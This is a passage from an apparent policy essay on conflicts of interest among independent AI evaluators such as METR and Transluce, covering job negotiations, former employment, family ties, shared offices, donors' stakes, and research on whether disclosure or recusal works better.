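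Even with the disclosure, readers had to rely on the evaluators' judgement because Anthropic had redacted most of METR's key evidence. The hope of a job at Anthropic might have influenced that judgement. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so a job offer that included equity could have been worth a lot.

US law is stricter with government officials. A federal official who is negotiating for a job with an organisation commits a crime by taking part in a matter that affects its finances, unless they have a waiver. It seems sensible to stop AI evaluators too from assessing an organisation while negotiating for a job there, because they choose when to begin talks and can usually wait until the report is out.

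Bak-Coleman's other two examples involve past work for OpenAI. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI and three other companies. The report credits him under evaluations and infrastructure, but its AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his old job. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its published account of GPT-4o's testing. He later helped write Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o.

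Cunningham wrote publicly about his move, and Hewitt mentions the consulting on his website, but a reader of the reports would have had to look elsewhere to learn of either connection. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, which would cover both cases. Federal ethics rules generally use a one-year period for former employers.

A former employee of an AI company may be biased for or against it. Some still have friends there, own shares or feel fond of the place, while others left because they were angry with it. Either would be a reason to tell readers about the past job. A former employee who knows how OpenAI monitors its models can still help a lot by telling colleagues which questions to ask, and leave them to decide how serious the answers are.

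This is also the best reply to the defence Curi reported in September, that the field is small and the expertise is in the companies. That is true, and METR gained some of that expertise by recruiting an Anthropic employee that month. But the defence doesn't justify having a newcomer from Anthropic assess Anthropic in their first year, when METR also works on OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Medicine has a similar shortage of experts without conflicts of interest. In writing their joint treatment guidelines, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. METR could likewise let a former employee explain the evidence but not help decide the conclusions.

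### Relatives, friends and shared offices

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gap in rules about relatives with a story about the dolls Raggedy Ann and Andy. Andy gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. A rule about spouses and dependents wouldn't cover his sister.

A spouse's work is probably a more common problem than a sister's shares. In the Hugging Face case, a lead investigator's spouse, Paul Christiano, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation only after the investigation. That timing removes much of the objection, but not all of it if the couple expected the appointment during the investigation. Curi did not report when discussions about the appointment began.

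Under the federal ethics rules, an official should consider standing aside when their spouse is, or is seeking to become, a director or employee of an organisation involved in the case. The official's agency can still let them take part if it decides that their help matters more than the doubts about their impartiality. By contrast, Transluce's minimum rule would require recusal for a spouse's significant financial interest, but not clearly for an unpaid board seat, even though an unpaid tie can matter a great deal to someone.

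Friendships are harder to write rules about. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, argues that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people under audit, would have to step aside.

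Sharing a building may help METR hear things it wouldn't learn through a formal request, and the research on closed bank offices suggests that proximity can improve oversight. But bank examiners work from a separate office, while METR's staff at Constellation could have lunch near the people they assess every day, including the day a critical report comes out. That familiarity could soften METR's judgement without anyone intending it to. METR could keep most of the benefit by working somewhere else and visiting often.

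The family and professional ties also extend to the people who pay for evaluations. Gyges gives the example of Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk formerly called Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. While it was still called Open Philanthropy, the funder supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut that tie, but points to a recent $10 million grant from a Coefficient Giving-funded programme at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes this is a guess.

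### Future access and donors' stakes

Two of Bak-Coleman's criticisms concern pressures that aren't specific to any one staff member. He argues that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's hope of being given access again, and that it lets donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them to readers.

The criticism about access is correct, but it is hard to address through a disclosure standard. Every evaluator with a short contract would have to make the same statement, so readers would learn little from it. Stronger contracts could do more. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues when findings are unflattering. A report could also state whether the evaluator was negotiating its next contract while writing, so that readers could at least tell an active negotiation from a general hope of further work.

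The charge about donors is stronger. Transluce discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. That is unusually open, but the policy counts only people who were employees when they gave. A donor who resigned a month before giving and kept their shares wouldn't be counted, and neither would an investor who never worked at either company.

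METR can't take donations from current employees of the leading AI companies, and it names many of its donors, but readers have to find out for themselves what each donor owns. For example, the list includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies largely on money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. METR could ask its larger donors whether they hold stakes in AI companies and publish the answers.

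The effect of such a stake on an evaluation is less clear than critics imply. Tallinn has spent years warning about the dangers of AI, and may well want METR to be hard on Anthropic even if it loses him money. A donor who cared only about returns would have little reason to fund METR. As far as outsiders can tell, the stakes therefore damage the appearance of independence more than independence of mind.

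A tie to one company can also make an evaluator too harsh on another. Transluce is assessing OpenAI, and gets five times as much money from employees of OpenAI's main rival as from OpenAI employees. Goodfire is also assessing OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. It isn't clear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investor with a small stake usually has little. But OpenAI could fairly worry that the findings will be biased and that its secrets will reach Anthropic. Cardiology guideline writers treat a tie to a competitor's product as a conflict in its own right, and AEF-1 could easily do the same.

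### An experiment in which disclosure backfired

AEF-1 relies mainly on telling readers about ties and letting them judge. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether this works.

Students guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. They earned more for more accurate guesses. Each got advice from another student who had studied the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and in half of those cases the guesser learned of this incentive before using the advice.

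| What the adviser was paid for | Did the guesser know? | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess | No | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24 | $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, guessing about $6 below it on average, compared with $3 for those who didn't know. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, which more than offset the guessers' larger adjustment. Disclosure left the guessers earning less and the advisers earning more.

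Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the doubt they expect, or they may feel that exaggerating is acceptable because the other person has been warned. The guessers knew about the bias but did not know how large it was. Readers of METR's November assessment were in a similar position, since nobody could tell them whether the job talks should lower their confidence by 1% or by 30%.

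The advisers were students who had no reputation to protect and would probably never meet the guessers again. METR's staff, by contrast, publish under their own names, and their reputations would suffer if a later accident exposed a misleading report. The experiment also gave the advisers no way to avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn down the conflicted pay beforehand. More of them did so when they knew they would have to disclose it.

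The best argument for disclosure rules is probably that an evaluator who knows the report will mention any job talks has a reason to postpone them. This works only if the rule specifies in advance which ties must be disclosed, and evaluators can't tell from AEF-1's question about "simultaneous" work that job talks will be published.

### When an evaluator should stand aside

Recusal is better than disclosure when a tie is strong, only one person has it, and somebody else can do the work. Talks about a job at the company usually meet these conditions, as does a spouse's position there. At an organisation as small as METR, replacing one member of a team would be inconvenient, particularly if that person already knows which records to read, but it would be much easier than persuading sceptical readers that the job talks made no difference.

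Standing aside when job talks begin doesn't address work the evaluator has already done. The credit analysts inflated their ratings before they left, when only they may have known their plans. Since 2010, when an analyst goes to work for a company they helped to rate within the previous year, US law has required the rating agency to review those ratings and correct any that the conflict influenced. An AI evaluation organization could adopt the same rule without a change in the law or limits on where its staff can work. If a staff member joined OpenAI, for example, a colleague would reread that person's last year of work on OpenAI, looking especially at problems they had noticed and decided not to pursue.

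The colleague would need access to the confidential evidence, perhaps months after the contract had ended, so evaluators would have to negotiate that access at the start.

Recusal is little use when a whole organisation shares the tie. If everyone at METR stood aside because of its donors or its office, nobody would be left to do the assessment. The realistic choice is to disclose the tie and take steps to weaken it, such as finding donors without stakes in the companies.

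People can't recuse themselves from their beliefs either. Some of METR's critics object less to its links with the companies than to those with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can and often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and calls for more research on them. A person who thinks AI could kill everyone may see a warning in an ambiguous result that someone who finds the idea absurd might dismiss as noise. Choosing only people with no opinion would exclude nearly everyone who has studied the question. The forum's letter proposes that companies embed several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements,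 so that readers can see which conclusions depend on who did the evaluation.
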